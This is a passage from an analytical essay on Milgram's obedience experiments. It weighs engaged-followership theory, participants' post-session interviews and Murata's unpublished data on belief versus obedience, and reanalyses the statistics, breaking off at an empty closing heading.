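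So participants heard at the same moment that they had hurt no one and that they had helped with something important, and either could explain their cheerfulness. During the session, a teacher thought he was helping with research on memory and punishment. When he later wrote that he supported experiments that help us to understand people, he was endorsing a study of obedience. He hadn't known about that study when he pressed the switches, so his approval of it can't have been his motive.

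Reicher himself described the change in an email to The American Scholar. As long as participants could not see the scientific benefit, he wrote, they were "confused, ambivalent, even troubled", and they became content once Milgram had persuaded them that the cause was noble. This plausibly explains how Milgram reconciled people to what they had done. But it fits poorly with the claim that a sense of noble purpose had led them to continue to 450 volts, because on this account much of that sense came afterwards.

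Reicher and Haslam also found that engagement with the science had no relation to how much stress participants had felt during the session, as we'd expect if the commitment came mostly from the report. A commitment already present in the laboratory might have eased the conflict, or perhaps sharpened it. But it could also have eased the stress of some participants and added to the stress of others, leaving no overall relation.

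Participants sent their comments to Milgram, who had just thanked them for advancing science, and politeness alone would have produced some of the warm replies. Defiant participants replied too, and they had their own reasons to be glad they had taken part. In 2017 two other researchers challenged the theory using interviews recorded right after the sessions. Reporting their work, The Psychologist called the written answers "delayed, post-hoc justifications".

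The archive paper is stronger on ethics. Haslam and his colleagues argue there that Milgram's main wrong was the way he relieved his participants' stress, by teaching them that harming others is acceptable in a good cause, rather than the stress itself. The timing of the comments doesn't weaken this argument, which concerns how Milgram changed his participants' views afterwards.

### Does a committed teacher have to believe in the harm?

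Haslam and Reicher say that engaged followers "know full well what they are doing and believe it to be right". But a teacher who wanted the experiment to succeed could have continued to the last switch without that knowledge.

Three hypothetical teachers all care about the research but hold different beliefs about the shocks. A postal clerk believes that the learner is in pain but trusts the experimenter to keep him safe. A salesman thinks that the learner may be seriously injured and accepts this for the sake of what science will learn. An engineer has guessed that the learner is an actor and plays along to avoid spoiling the study. Each identifies with the experimenter, would rather be told what the experiment needs than be given orders, and might write to Milgram afterwards that he was happy to help. The evidence for engaged followership fits all three, but only the salesman is willing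 to do serious harm for a good cause.

Identifying with a scientist probably makes the clerk's kind of trust more likely. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2016) describe the bond between teacher and experimenter as one of loyalty, trust and helpfulness. Someone who trusts a scientist's purpose will usually also believe him when he says the shocks cause no permanent tissue damage. One participant wrote that he had disliked the thought of shocking anyone but had "complete confidence in the instructor" and in the kind of experiment it was. He may have been confident that the research was worth the learner's pain, or that the instructor would not let the pain go too far, and quite possibly he had never separated the two.

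This brings the theory close to Orne's view that volunteers want the study to succeed and assume that the experimenter has a good reason for whatever he asks. Orne and Holland argue that this trust leads the volunteer to infer that the learner isn't really suffering, whereas Haslam and Reicher argue that it leads him to accept the suffering.

On pain, Haslam and Reicher have the stronger case. Most of Milgram's obedient participants told him they had thought the learner was getting painful shocks, and Caspar's agents, who knew theirs were real, often gave helping science as a reason for obeying. People do accept someone else's pain for the sake of research. In the virtual-reality experiments, however, the students who had first written about the value of science tried hardest to help the learner. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, who include supporters of the theory, declined to count this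 in its favour. The result suggests, at least, that caring about the science doesn't always compete with caring about the learner.

The evidence on danger counts against engaged followership. Mixon's actors all defied the experimenter once it was clear that he believed the learner was being seriously harmed, although the scientific purpose had not changed. If commitment to the science were enough to justify serious injury, some of them should have continued, though actors may not behave as real teachers would.

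The distinction matters most for Haslam and Reicher's comparison of Milgram's participants with Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. They argue, with support from recent historians, that Eichmann knew what he was doing and was proud of it, rather than being a mindless clerk. He knew that the people on his trains would die, whereas a teacher who trusted Yale to look after the learner thought he was doing something painful but useful, even as the learner shouted to be let go. To resemble Eichmann, the teacher would have had to expect the learner to be badly injured and still go on for the good of science.

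## What participants said minutes after the session: the interviews studied in 2017 and 2018

Participants wrote the cheerful comments in Box 44 after Milgram had told them that nobody was hurt. The Yale archive also holds explanations they gave in the laboratory within minutes of finishing. John Williams, the biology teacher who played the experimenter, often asked them at the end of the session why they had gone on or stopped. Milgram secretly recorded hundreds of these conversations.

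The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, were the first to study the recordings closely. Most of the obedient participants they listened to said that the learner wasn't really being harmed. This seems to support Orne and Holland, but whether it does depends on what the participants meant by harm and what the staff had already told them.

### What the staff told people before they went home

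The writer Gina Perry, who spent four years on Milgram's papers and recordings, found that most participants did not learn before leaving that the shocks were fake. For decades readers had assumed that everyone did, because Milgram's 1963 paper describes the end of the session under the heading "Interview and dehoax". In the first 18 conditions, about 600 people went home believing that they had shocked a man. Most of them learned the truth only from the report that Milgram mailed in July 1962, according to Griggs and Whitehead (2015) in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments in introductory social psychology textbooks*. Alan Elms, who assisted Milgram in the first four conditions, confirmed Perry's account, as Brannigan (2013) notes in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*.

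Milgram was afraid that word would spread through New Haven, so he had the staff tell participants a false story instead of the truth. As Russell describes it, they apparently said that the machine was calibrated for "mice and small rats" and that its alarming labels applied to those animals, so the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. Brannigan adds that the explanation took about two minutes and left no room for questions. Williams sometimes skipped it without Milgram's knowledge, and many of the participants who later met the psychiatrist Paul Errera said that they had received no explanation at all. The staff told the truth in the laboratory only in the last few conditions, numbered 19 to 24 in the archive, and Milgram's documentary film shows only people who were told it.

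Someone who accepted the small-animal story would have gone home thinking that the shocks had reached the learner but hurt him less than he let on, and that he had never been in danger. The postal clerk believed nearly the same thing while he was pressing the switches. So when a participant in an early condition said that the learner hadn't been harmed, he may have worked this out during the session or heard it from Williams a minute before.

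The story didn't reassure everyone. One participant wrote that he had spent the night in a cold sweat, with nightmares, because he feared he "might have killed that man in the chair". Either Williams hadn't told him the story or the participant hadn't believed it.

The staff's explanations could also have affected later memories of belief. By the time someone from the first 18 conditions answered the belief question, he might have heard from the staff that the shocks were real but weak, and then from Milgram that there had been none. He would have had to set both accounts aside to recall what he had thought while pressing the switches. A man with vague doubts may have dropped them when the staff assured him the machine worked, and later remembered having believed all along. Or he may have taken Milgram's report as proof that his doubts were right, and remembered them as stronger than they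 had been.

Participants in the last conditions learned the truth on the day of their session. Comparing their answers with those of earlier participants would give some idea of how much the small-animal story mattered, but Milgram's published table combines everyone's answers.

There is experimental evidence that what researchers say afterwards changes how people feel about having taken part. In a Milgram-like experiment in 1970 that Gibson describes in *The Obedience Experiments*, Ring, Wallston and Corey varied the explanation they gave participants at the end. Those who got a full explanation that approved of what they had done were generally positive, while those who got none were more negative. This is one more reason to discount the happy comments on Milgram's questionnaire. It is less relevant to whether his participants believed the shocks were real, since people can change their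 minds about whether an experiment was worthwhile without changing what they remember believing.

### How Hollander and Turowetz sorted the explanations

Turowetz and Hollander, in *Explaining Milgram*, list the five conditions from which they took their recordings. Those conditions fall on both sides of the change in what the staff told people:

| Condition | Number in the archive | Truth told in the laboratory? | Obedient |
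|---|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, voice protests | 2 | No | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 3 | No | 16 of 40 |
| Women as teachers | 20 | Yes | 26 of 40 |
| Office in Bridgeport | 23 | Yes | 19 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 24 | Yes | 3 of 20 |

They had recordings of 117 interviews and analysed the 91 in which the participant gave at least one explanation of their actions. Of these participants, 46 had obeyed the experimenter and 45 had defied him. The 91 were about half of everyone who took part in the five conditions, which is a large sample for research on the archive.

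Hollander and Turowetz transcribed the interviews, listened to them repeatedly, and sorted the reasons that people gave for continuing after the learner had asked to be let out. They counted reasons that participants volunteered as well as answers to Williams's questions. Defiant participants could be counted too, if they had given at least one more shock before they refused. The obedient participants gave four kinds of reason, and many gave more than one:

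| Reason for continuing | Obedient participants who gave it | In a participant's words |
|---|---|---|
| The learner was not really being harmed | 33 of 46 (72%) | "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me" |
| They were following instructions | 27 of 46 (59%) | |
| The experiment was important | 11 of 46 (24%) | "I thought the experiment, uh, depended on my going ahead" |
| They had a contract to fulfil | 5 of 46 (about 10%) | "yer paying me the money for my time" |

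The quotations come from Jarrett (2017), *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*. Defiant participants gave each of these reasons less often than obedient ones. That was partly inevitable, because someone who stopped soon after the learner's first demand had much less to explain than someone who went on to 450 volts. Defiant participants also gave three kinds of reason for stopping.

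The 72% covers only the people who explained themselves. If all 26 participants whom Hollander and Turowetz left out had been obedient, the share would fall to 33 of 72, or 46%. That is an extreme assumption, so the true share among obedient participants is probably well above half. But Jarrett's headline, that most of Milgram's participants "realised" the experiments were not really dangerous, goes further. It implies that they knew this at the time, and it refers to participants in general, although half of the people interviewed had refused to go on.

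### What people meant by "not harmed"

The man who said "you woulda stopped me" was reasoning from the experimenter's behaviour. He thought a responsible person was watching for danger and would step in if needed. He didn't deny that the learner was getting shocks or that they hurt. Of the four beliefs that matter here, he lacked only the belief that the experimenter would permit serious harm, and perhaps the belief that the shocks were dangerous.

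Another obedient participant explained that he "just figured that somebody had let him out". He seems to have stopped believing partway through that the learner was getting the shocks, as participants in Holland's pilot sessions did. He must have been in a condition where he couldn't see the learner, and he was probably trying to make sense of the silence after 330 volts. A man like this could have given more than 20 shocks before he stopped believing the learner was getting them.

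Turowetz and Hollander say that people in this category thought the shocks posed no danger, despite strong signs that they did. They call how people reached this view "doing being ordinary". A participant begins by assuming that the situation is what it appears to be, a harmless study of memory run by a competent scientist. When the learner screams and the scientist stays calm, the participant keeps that assumption by deciding that the learner can't be in real trouble. In the 2017 paper, they write that participants presented the situation as "benign, albeit uncomfortable".

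Participants could think that the learner wasn't being harmed without thinking that he was acting. In Milgram's questionnaire, 73.8% of obedient participants said they had fully or probably believed the learner was getting painful shocks, while 72% of the obedient participants in the interviews said he wasn't really being harmed. The simplest way to reconcile these figures is that many people thought the shocks were painful but harmless. If both percentages held for the same group and people answered accurately, at least 45% of obedient participants held both beliefs. This calculation is rough, because the interviews cover only five conditions and people answered different questions months apart.

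In 1976, Mantell and Panzarella described the same attitude among people who took part in a repetition of the experiment at the Max Planck Institute in Germany. They remarked that participants seemed to feel that the institute "would not let anything dreadful happen". Griggs and Whitehead cite this in support of Orne and Holland. It supports Orne and Holland's claim that people trusted the institution, but someone can trust an institution to prevent something dreadful without thinking that its shock machine is a prop.

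Some participants may have doubted the shocks more than they admitted. Their interviewer was the man who had just run the session, a practice Orne had advised against, and a participant who suspected him of lying might have said "I trusted you not to hurt him" to be polite. The interviews therefore probably understate how many people thought there were no shocks, though we can't say by how much.

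### Trust as a sign of identification

Hollander and Turowetz argued that their results counted against engaged followership. If people had gone on because they believed in the science, many should have said so, but only 24% of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, even though Hollander and Turowetz defined this category as broadly as they could. It included the man who thought the experiment "depended on" him, although he may only have been worried about spoiling someone's data. Some participants did fit the theory well, such as one who had complied because he "liked the idea of the experiment". But according to Jarrett, only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific".

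Haslam and Reicher (2018), in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, accepted the data but gave two reasons why their theory still holds. One is that Williams's questions put participants in the position of defending themselves against an accusation and didn't invite them to talk about the value of science. In one exchange, a participant began to describe when he would have stopped, and Williams replied that he hadn't stopped. A man in that position will try to show that he did nothing wrong, and the quickest way to do that is to deny that he harmed anyone.

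This is a good reason not to treat the interviews as a neutral survey of motives, but it doesn't quite explain why so few people mentioned the science. Someone accused of hurting a man for no good reason would be expected to give his reason if he believed he had one, and people who have done harm for a cause usually mention it. Haslam and Reicher could answer that participants had no need to tell a scientist that science matters, since he already agreed. That may be true, but then the fact that the other 76% didn't mention it is not evidence for or against the theory, which needs other support.

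Their other, more ambitious argument is that trusting the experimenter was itself a way of following him. On this view, participants accepted his assurances because they found him credible as a scientist, and they found him credible because they saw themselves as being on his side. "You woulda stopped me" would then express identification with him, and the most common explanation in the interviews would be evidence for engaged followership.

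We trust many people with whom we feel no common cause, though we do tend to believe people we identify with. A bus passenger trusts the driver to know the road, and Orne's volunteers in Sydney put their fingers in acid because they assumed that someone competent had made it safe, whatever they thought of the research. Turowetz and Hollander similarly observe that the Milgram participants who said the learner wasn't harmed treated Williams as competent, but gave no sign of approving of his study or of how he had handled the learner's protests. If any trust in an expert counts as identification with him, engaged followership is compatible with almost anything an obedient participant might say.

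The argument also weakens the theory somewhat. A participant who trusted Williams to prevent serious harm may have been a loyal follower, but he resembles the postal clerk, not the salesman who accepted the learner's injury for the sake of science.

Hollander and Turowetz (2018), in *Multiple compliant processes*, praised the reanalysis but were not persuaded that engaged followership had worked in the way and to the extent that Haslam and Reicher claimed. They concluded that obedience has several explanations, including engaged followership. The data favour this conclusion, since the 46 obedient participants gave 76 explanations between them, and at least 14 must have said both that they were following instructions and that the learner wasn't being harmed.

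Participants could have given both explanations for different reasons. One may have taken the order as information, reasoning that the shocks must be safe if a scientist who knew the machine kept telling him to go on. Another may have been offering whatever excuses he could think of, in which case neither explanation is worth much as evidence. The remark that Williams would have stopped him supports more than one theory, because the participant is also handing responsibility to Williams, as people do in Milgram's agentic state.

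An experiment could separate ordinary trust from identification by varying the experimenter's competence and the appeal of his purpose separately. In one version, an expert on electrical safety might test something trivial. In another, a likable researcher with an inspiring project might plainly not understand the machine. The inspiring researcher should still reassure people if their trust comes from identification, but only the expert should if they rely on competence. Milgram's conditions don't allow this comparison, because the same man supplied the expertise and the scientific purpose in nearly all of them. The closest evidence comes from Mixon's actors, who became defiant once the experimenter seemed to believe the harm was real. This suggests that they had been relying on his judgement about safety.

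### Whether an excuse reveals a belief

Both sides in the 2018 exchange relied on what participants said after the session, to a man who had just asked them to explain their behavior. Milgram had suggested that obedient participants might convince themselves the shocks weren't real in order to feel better about what they had done. This concern applies more strongly to the interviews than to the questionnaire, because participants had not yet had time to come to terms with what had happened, and many had just been sweating and arguing.

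Milgram was readier to believe participants who said they were following instructions than those who said they thought the learner was safe. In 1974 he wrote that people who say they were only doing their duty when they did something terrible aren't inventing an alibi but honestly reporting the state of mind that submission to authority produced. Yet the interviews contain both explanations, sometimes from the same person within a few minutes, and there's no obvious reason to believe one and doubt the other. Milgram's theory depended on the first explanation being sincere, and it would be weaker if the second were sincere too.

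If we follow Gibson's warning against inferring beliefs from such remarks, we should distrust both. The warning is sensible for a single remark but less convincing for a pattern, since people who want to excuse themselves can choose among many excuses, and the participants chose this one more than any other. They must at least have thought Williams would find it plausible.

The staff sometimes suggested the excuse that a participant had known the shocks were fake. In the condition with friends and relatives, Milgram told a man who had gone to 450 volts that his friend had not really been shocked. Then, in a passage that Russell quotes, Milgram proposed what to say to the friend: "let's tell him" that "you knew you weren't giving him the shocks". He understood that claiming to have known was the kindest excuse for someone who had obeyed, and any participant could have thought of it without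 his help. The small-animal story gave people in the early conditions a similar excuse, because they could tell themselves that the shocks had been weak.

Researchers could use the existing recordings to test the effect of these two kinds of help. People in the first two of Hollander and Turowetz's five conditions never learned in the laboratory that the shocks were fake, while people in the other three did. If participants were mainly repeating what the staff had told them, those in the first two conditions should say that the shocks were too weak to do damage, and those in the other three should be more likely to say that they had guessed there weren't any. If people in both groups said that Williams would have stopped them, they were more likely reporting something they had thought during the session, because neither of the staff's explanations included that idea. With 46 obedient people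 spread over five conditions, only a large difference would show up. Separating what people said before the staff explained anything from what they said afterwards would also help.

Many of those who claimed to have trusted the experimenter probably had. Williams had assured them that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, so they had a reason to trust him during the session. Also, a participant who only wanted to clear himself could have given a better excuse by saying that he knew the whole thing was fake. A participant who said "you woulda stopped me" was admitting that he might have been hurting someone and had left it to another person to decide when to stop.

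Participants who sincerely said in the interview that they had trusted that the learner was safe may still have been less confident during the session than they sounded. A teacher may have half believed that the learner was safe and half feared that he was dying when he pressed the switch, then remembered only the reassuring thought when Williams asked him why. He would be honestly reporting the thought that had let him continue, but overstating how confident he had been in it.

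## Murata's unpublished analysis and the dispute over it, 1962 to 2024

The interviews that Hollander and Turowetz studied show how obedient participants explained themselves, but not whether people who believed the shocks were real behaved differently from those who doubted it. Milgram had the data to check this, because his questionnaire recorded what each participant had believed and his laboratory records showed how far each had gone in giving shocks. His research assistant, Taketo Murata, compared the two, but Milgram never published the result.

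### Murata's comparison

Murata split the participants in each of the 23 conditions into those who said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks and those who reported less than full belief, then compared the highest shocks each group had given. According to Perry and colleagues, who later reanalysed his work, the full believers gave lower maximum shocks on average in 18 conditions.

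Average shock levels show differences that Milgram's labels miss. Suppose five of ten believers and five of ten doubters go to 450 volts. By Milgram's rule, the two groups are equally obedient. But if the remaining believers stop at 150 volts and the remaining doubters at 300, the believers average 300 volts and the doubters 375.

If belief had nothing to do with behaviour, the believers' average would be lower in about half the conditions, and in 18 or more of them only about once in 190 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. Murata compared participants within each condition, where every teacher was the same distance from the learner. Pooling all the conditions could mislead, because the versions with the learner in the same room may have been both more convincing and harder to go through with. That would link belief to defiance in the totals even if belief had no effect.

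*Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) reports that Milgram wrote at the bottom of the analysis that nobody could take the results seriously, because participants were of course more likely to claim afterwards that they had suspected a hoax. He made the same objection in his 1974 book, and it is a reasonable one. It is also consistent with his use of the questionnaire as evidence that most participants believed the shocks were real, because if obedient participants exaggerated their doubts, the true level of belief was higher than they reported. But it did not justify withholding the comparison from readers, who could have weighed the objection themselves.

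The analysis stayed in the archive until Gina Perry found it. According to Brannigan, she took an interest in Milgram after acquaintances told her about a repetition of his experiment at La Trobe University in Melbourne in 1973 and 1974. Several participants were still suffering decades later. Perry summarised Murata's findings in her 2012 book, *Behind the Shock Machine*, then reanalysed the data with Brannigan, Richard Wanner and Henderikus Stam.

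### What made people suspicious

Perry also collected participants' written accounts of the clues that gave the experiment away, and Brannigan lists many of these clues in his 2013 review of her book. One man, who wrote to Milgram the day after his session, had worked out that both slips in the hat probably read "Teacher". He also thought the learner oddly uninterested, distrusted the one-way mirrors, and noticed that the learner did not get a cheque at the same time as him. In Milgram's instructions, which Russell quotes, the experimenter pretends he forgot to pay the teacher, then says he will pay the learner later to avoid unstrapping him. Another participant saw the learner's cheque, which was dog-eared, as though it had been used many times.

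Some participants noticed a speaker in the learner's room and thought his voice should have been coming through the door but wasn't. Many thought, correctly, that they were hearing recordings. Some tested the learner by asking him to tap on the wall if he could hear them, and he didn't. One teacher deliberately lowered the shock and thought the learner sounded as if he was in more pain. Many practically shouted the right answers, but this didn't change the learner's choices. Many also offered to change places with him, but nobody accepted.

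Some participants doubted the story because they didn't think that Yale would let anyone take such punishment, or that a man under medical care for his heart would agree to it.

These clues bear on different beliefs. Someone who recognises a recording has good reason to think that the learner is getting no shocks. Someone who guesses that the draw was rigged knows only that the experimenter lied about assigning the roles, and the learner could still be in pain. Someone who thinks Yale wouldn't allow the learner to be harmed may doubt that the shocks are real, or only that they are dangerous. A teacher who asks the learner to tap on the wall is looking for reassurance, which he wouldn't need if he were sure that the experiment was a sham. Brannigan says that the clues did not always lead to outright disbelief.

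He also says that the suspicious participants played along because they assumed that no one would hurt a volunteer on purpose and that it was all for the good of science. Their comments show that they had doubts, but to find out whether those doubts kept them pressing the switches, we have to compare them with participants who believed the shocks were real.

### What "two and a half times" means

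Perry and colleagues analysed 656 questionnaires, and 56% of the respondents had defied the experimenter. In *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, Dolan (2019) quotes Perry as saying that defiance was "two and a half" times more likely among people who thought the learner was suffering. Most readers would take this to mean that if 25% of the doubters defied, 62% of the believers did.

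Milgram's published table shows that this can't be right. He gave the percentages choosing each answer to the belief question for obedient and defiant participants separately. If 56% of 656 people defied, there were about 367 defiant and 289 obedient participants, and applying Milgram's percentages to these totals gives the approximate number of people in each group:

| What the participant chose | Obeyed | Defied | Share who obeyed |
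|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 138 | 229 | 38% |
| Had some doubts, but believed he probably was | 75 | 83 | 47% |
| Wasn't sure | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| Thought he probably was not | 47 | 28 | 63% |
| Was certain he was not | 11 | 5 | 69% |
| Everyone | 289 | 367 | 44% |

Of the full believers, 62% defied, compared with 48% of everyone else, so the believers were about 1.3 times as likely to defy. Even among the 16 people who were certain that there were no shocks, 5 (31%) defied. No group in the table defied rarely enough to make the believers two and a half times as likely to defy.

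Perry's figure is most likely an odds ratio. The odds of defiance are the number of people who defied divided by the number who didn't. They were 229 to 138 for full believers, or about 1.7 to 1, and 138 to 151 for everyone else, or about 0.9 to 1. The odds for full believers were therefore 1.8 times as high. The odds ratio is 2.6 if we instead compare the people Milgram counted as believers, who chose either of the top two answers, with those who thought there were probably or certainly no shocks.

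Researchers usually get odds ratios from logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates how much a factor such as belief multiplies the odds of defying, while holding constant other factors, such as which version of the experiment a person was in. Perry mentioned only "more sophisticated statistical techniques" to Dolan, but 2.5 is a plausible odds ratio from logistic regression. The value would depend on whom the researchers counted as believers and which other factors they included.

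When an outcome is common, an odds ratio can make the difference between groups seem larger than it is. If half the doubters defy, an odds ratio of 2.5 means 71% of the believers do, about 1.4 times the doubters' rate.

Chance could explain the five conditions in which Murata did not find that full believers gave lower shocks. Each condition had about 28 questionnaires, and in groups that small, a gap like the one in the table, where 38% of full believers and 52% of everyone else obeyed, would often reverse by chance. If the true gap were the same in every condition, we should expect about five reversals in 23. This is only a rough check, because Murata compared average shocks and not obedience rates, but the exceptions give us no reason to think that belief mattered in some conditions and not in others.

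### How much obedience suspicion could explain

Perry told Dolan that the results upend the traditional account of the experiments as a demonstration of slavish obedience. The results do show a real association between belief and obedience. If the two were unrelated, a gap as large as that between 38% and 52% would appear less than once in a thousand tries. But the association can explain only a small amount of the obedience.

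If everyone had fully believed in the shocks, and the doubters had then obeyed as often as the full believers did, obedience would have been 38% instead of 44%. About 247 people would have gone to the end instead of 289. By this estimate, suspicion accounts for 42 of the obedient participants, or about one in seven.

We can raise the estimate by assuming that every obedient participant who had any doubt would have stopped if he had believed. That removes 151 of the 289, leaving 138 who said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks and who went to 450 volts anyway. They are 21% of everyone who returned a questionnaire. The assumption is far too generous to the incredulity hypothesis, because it requires the doubters to be much more compassionate than the believers, 38% of whom obeyed. Even this 21% is many times the 1.2% that Milgram's Yale seniors predicted, though they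 were guessing about a single condition.

Drawing on these data, Perry wrote, in a passage Smeulers quotes, that most participants defied the experimenter if they really thought the learner might be in pain. This is true of all the conditions combined, but Milgram designed many of them to make people stop, for example by having other teachers rebel or the experimenters disagree. In the condition where the learner protested through the wall, 60% of the full believers obeyed. Whether most believers defied orders therefore depends on how many of each kind of condition Milgram ran.

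Smeulers makes the opposite mistake when she argues that "still almost half" would have obeyed if we left out the people who seriously doubted the shocks. The figure in the table is 41%, whether or not we also leave out those who weren't sure. She is right, though, about the broader point that many people obeyed while thinking the shocks were at least probably real.

Perry also said that Milgram suppressed the data. Milgram did leave Murata's breakdown by condition unpublished, and the one condition whose figures he published made belief look less important than the totals do, because excluding the doubters hardly changed its result. But he published the totals in his book, so for nearly 40 years before Perry's book anyone could have worked out that full believers obeyed less often. His statement that leaving out the people who had not accepted the deception lowered obedience only "slightly"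 was also fair, since on his definition of belief obedience fell from 44% to 41%.

### The case against the incredulity hypothesis

In *True believers* (Doris, Niemi and Machery 2024), the philosophers John Doris and Edouard Machery and the psychologist Laura Niemi defend Milgram's view that participants generally believed the shocks were real. They argue that the opposing view, the incredulity hypothesis, isn't true in general, because it can't easily explain how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many repetitions, and because it conflicts with what participants said about themselves. They also wrote a shorter version for general readers, *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, in Scientific American.

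Doris and colleagues' most direct answer to Perry is that obedient and disobedient participants reported "very similar levels of belief". They use the same questionnaire as Perry and her colleagues, who looked at how many believers obeyed, but they look at how many obedient participants believed. Among obedient participants, 74% said that the learner was definitely or probably getting painful shocks, compared with 85% of defiant participants. If we score the five answers from 1 for certain disbelief to 5 for full belief, the obedient average 4.0 and the defiant 4.4.

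Only one in five obedient participants thought the learner was probably or certainly not getting shocks. This is strong evidence against the incredulity hypothesis, if the hypothesis is that participants generally did not believe in the shocks. But calling these numbers "very similar" hides a difference too large to put down to chance, and the questionnaire does not rule out the weaker claim that doubt made some people more willing to continue.

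Doris and colleagues add that researchers keep getting similar results. They say Milgram himself closely repeated his best-known result at least three times, and they have identified 20 other more or less faithful replications, including the French game show. Smeulers cites a claim by Beauvois and colleagues that more than 3,000 people in 12 countries have produced the same results every time. The results have been less uniform than that. Brannigan, following Perry, reports that obedience was lower than Milgram's in the Australian, Italian and German studies, and that the South African study was a student report on 16 people.

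Even if Milgram's results replicated every time, that would be little evidence that participants believed the shocks were real, because a researcher who copies his deception also copies the reasons to doubt it. Sometimes the researcher adds new reasons. In his partial replication, Burger told participants that the learner could leave at any point, and Brannigan asks what they were supposed to infer when the learner hollered but never quit.

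The replications that differ most from Milgram's experiment are more useful here. In one that Doris and colleagues describe, participants followed orders to torment job applicants with negative comments until the applicants failed a test and lost their chance of the job. A participant could have guessed that the applicant was an actor. But he could not have reassured himself that safe equipment or medical supervision would prevent the harm, because the harm was losing the job and the procedure was meant to cause it. If people obey at high rates in such a study, as Doris and colleagues say many do, trust in a laboratory's safety can't be the only reason people obey. But the harm is much milder than electrocution, so the study can't show that people would have gone to 450 volts without that trust.

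Their remaining argument is about the participants' distress. "Why would they be upset if they knew the shocks were fake?" they ask. Slater's volunteers became upset over a virtual woman they knew wasn't real, and in any case only 2.4% of Milgram's participants said they had been certain that the learner was getting no shocks. Bill Menold, whom Perry interviewed, was unsure whether the study was a sham and found it "unbelievably stressful". He was a "basket case" on the way home, and that night he consulted a neighbour who was an electrician. His distress is good evidence against the idea that participants confidently saw through the experiment, but not against the idea that many of them had doubts or that the doubts made it easier to go on.

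Smeulers noticed that Perry's findings seem to conflict, since her book describes some participants who suffered for years because they thought they had shocked a man and others who thought the experiment was staged. The findings are consistent if these were different people, or people like Menold who could not decide whether the shocks were real.

### Believing it "in the experiment"

The blog post *On Milgram Experiments* (2024) questions whether the participants' answers mean what Doris and colleagues take them to mean. It compares the participants with guests at a murder mystery party. A guest might say afterwards that he had believed the cook was the murderer, though he knew there had been no murder. He means that he thought the cook had the murderer's role. In the same way, a participant who said he had believed the learner was getting shocks may have meant that this was how the experiment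 was supposed to work.

The post offers this only as a possibility that the evidence doesn't rule out, and it rightly says that "I believed it" can have more than one meaning. But the wording of Milgram's questionnaire makes the possibility fairly unlikely. If a guest at the party is given five answers, and one is that he was certain nobody had been killed, he will choose that one. Milgram's questionnaire included the equivalent answer, and 16 out of 656 people chose it. The comparison also assumes that participants knew they were in a make-believe situation, whereas Milgram had told them that they were helping with a study of memory.

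The objection has more force for people who weren't thinking about whether the shocks were real during the session. Someone busy reading out word pairs and worrying about the next switch may have accepted the experiment's premises without asking himself whether they were true. Months later, he could honestly have reported full belief, though his belief would have been weaker than that of a man who searched the obituaries.

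The same post criticizes Doris, Niemi and Machery for moving too quickly from the finding that most participants believed in the pain to the conclusion that Milgram's work can help people resist authoritarian governments. It argues that Milgram's participants obeyed a scientist they assumed was competent, while people who have lived under such governments often say they complied to survive. The criticism is fair, because showing that most participants believed in the pain removes one objection to Milgram's conclusions but doesn't show that the same process is at work in a dictatorship.

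### Which came first

All the estimates so far assume that participants answered accurately, and that doubting the shocks were real made them obey. Milgram suspected that some participants doubted, or said they had, because they had obeyed.

Perry's result would disappear if about one in seven of all obedient participants had understated their belief to feel better. About 151 obedient participants reported less than full belief. If 43 of them had in fact fully believed, then 181 of 410 full believers obeyed, as did 108 of 246 others, a rate of 44% in both groups. If more than 43 had understated their belief, the full believers would be the more obedient group.

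Many of these participants would have had to distort their answers only slightly. The 75 obedient people who said they "had some doubts" were one step away from full belief, and most people can remember a doubt when they think back to a strange and unpleasant hour.

Milgram's explanation is less convincing for the 58 obedient participants who said there were probably or certainly no shocks. For people who gave these answers to have obeyed at the same rate as those Milgram counted as believers, about 32 of the 58, more than half, would have had to believe in the shocks and later misremember or misreport their belief by two or more steps on the scale. Some surely did, but the gap at this end of the scale is probably partly real. It matters less for the experiment as a whole because so few people gave these answers. If they had obeyed as often as the believers, about 21 fewer of the 656 participants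 would have been obedient, lowering the overall rate by three percentage points.

The error could also run in the opposite direction. Orne's pact of ignorance predicts that some participants would hide their doubts from Milgram. If 43 obedient participants claimed full belief out of politeness, the obedience rate would fall to 29% among real believers and rise to 58% among the others, doubling the gap. Suspicion would then explain about a third of the obedience, rather than the one-seventh implied by the answers as given.

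We can't tell from Murata's comparison which of these happened, because shading would push the results the same way in every condition. Chance is unlikely to explain why 18 of 23 conditions agree, but their agreement doesn't show that belief came first. Perry told Dolan that a significant reason participants refused was to spare the man pain. That is probably true of many of them, but we can't infer it from shock levels and a question about belief.

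Obedience could also have produced doubt without self-deception. A teacher who stopped at 150 volts had given ten shocks and heard the learner grunt, complain and ask to leave, as a real volunteer might. A teacher who went to the end gave at least 30 shocks and sat through the screams, the refusal to answer and the long silence, while the experimenter took notes. He had three times as many chances to notice the speaker, to try shouting an answer, or to wonder why nobody was checking on a man who had stopped responding. Some obedient participants may have become suspicious because they obeyed, and then answered Milgram's question truthfully.

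If this is right, late doubt explains only the later shocks. A man who began to doubt the shocks at 345 volts had already given 22 that he believed were real. The belief question asked about the session as a whole and had no option for someone who changed his mind. To detect such a change, researchers would have had to stop participants at different points and ask what they thought was happening, which would have ended the experiment for each of them.

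The cleaner solution is to choose at random which participants are given a reason to doubt the shocks, since their behaviour can't affect what the experimenter told them beforehand. Holland's comparison of informed and ordinary participants came closest to this. He found no significant difference in obedience, which fits the small effect in Milgram's table, though his groups were probably too small to detect such a small effect.

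### Taking the chance

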